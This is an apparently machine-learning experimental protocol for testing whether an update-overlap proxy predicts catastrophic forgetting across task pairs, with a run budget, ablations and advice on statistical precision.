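1. Choose 12 pairs of tasks with no task in common, and set four pairs aside. Write down the metric, the layers it covers, the expected sign and the target before training.
2. Train on each pair with two methods and four learning rates, without using the proxy. Repeat one setting per pair with two more seeds to measure noise.
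3. Report correlations within and across groups, with intervals that resample task pairs. Report selection regret among runs that learned the new task about equally well, next to the result of a random choice.
4. Scale the overlapping part of some finished updates up and down, restore their original length and retest the old task.
5. Train with the proxy as a penalty at five strengths, and repeat with a penalty on random directions. Report overlap, accuracy on both tasks and drop height.
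6. Repeat the analysis unchanged on the four pairs set aside, and search for updates with low overlap and high forgetting.

Apart from the search in the last step, this takes 240 training runs on new tasks: 96 for the basic comparison, 24 for the extra seeds and 120 for the two penalties. Comparing two methods on the same pairs with three seeds would take 72 runs. Rescaling finished updates requires only evaluation.

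With a smaller budget, it is better to cut seeds before task pairs, because the precision of the results depends mostly on the number of pairs. Even with 12 independent pairs, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.9.
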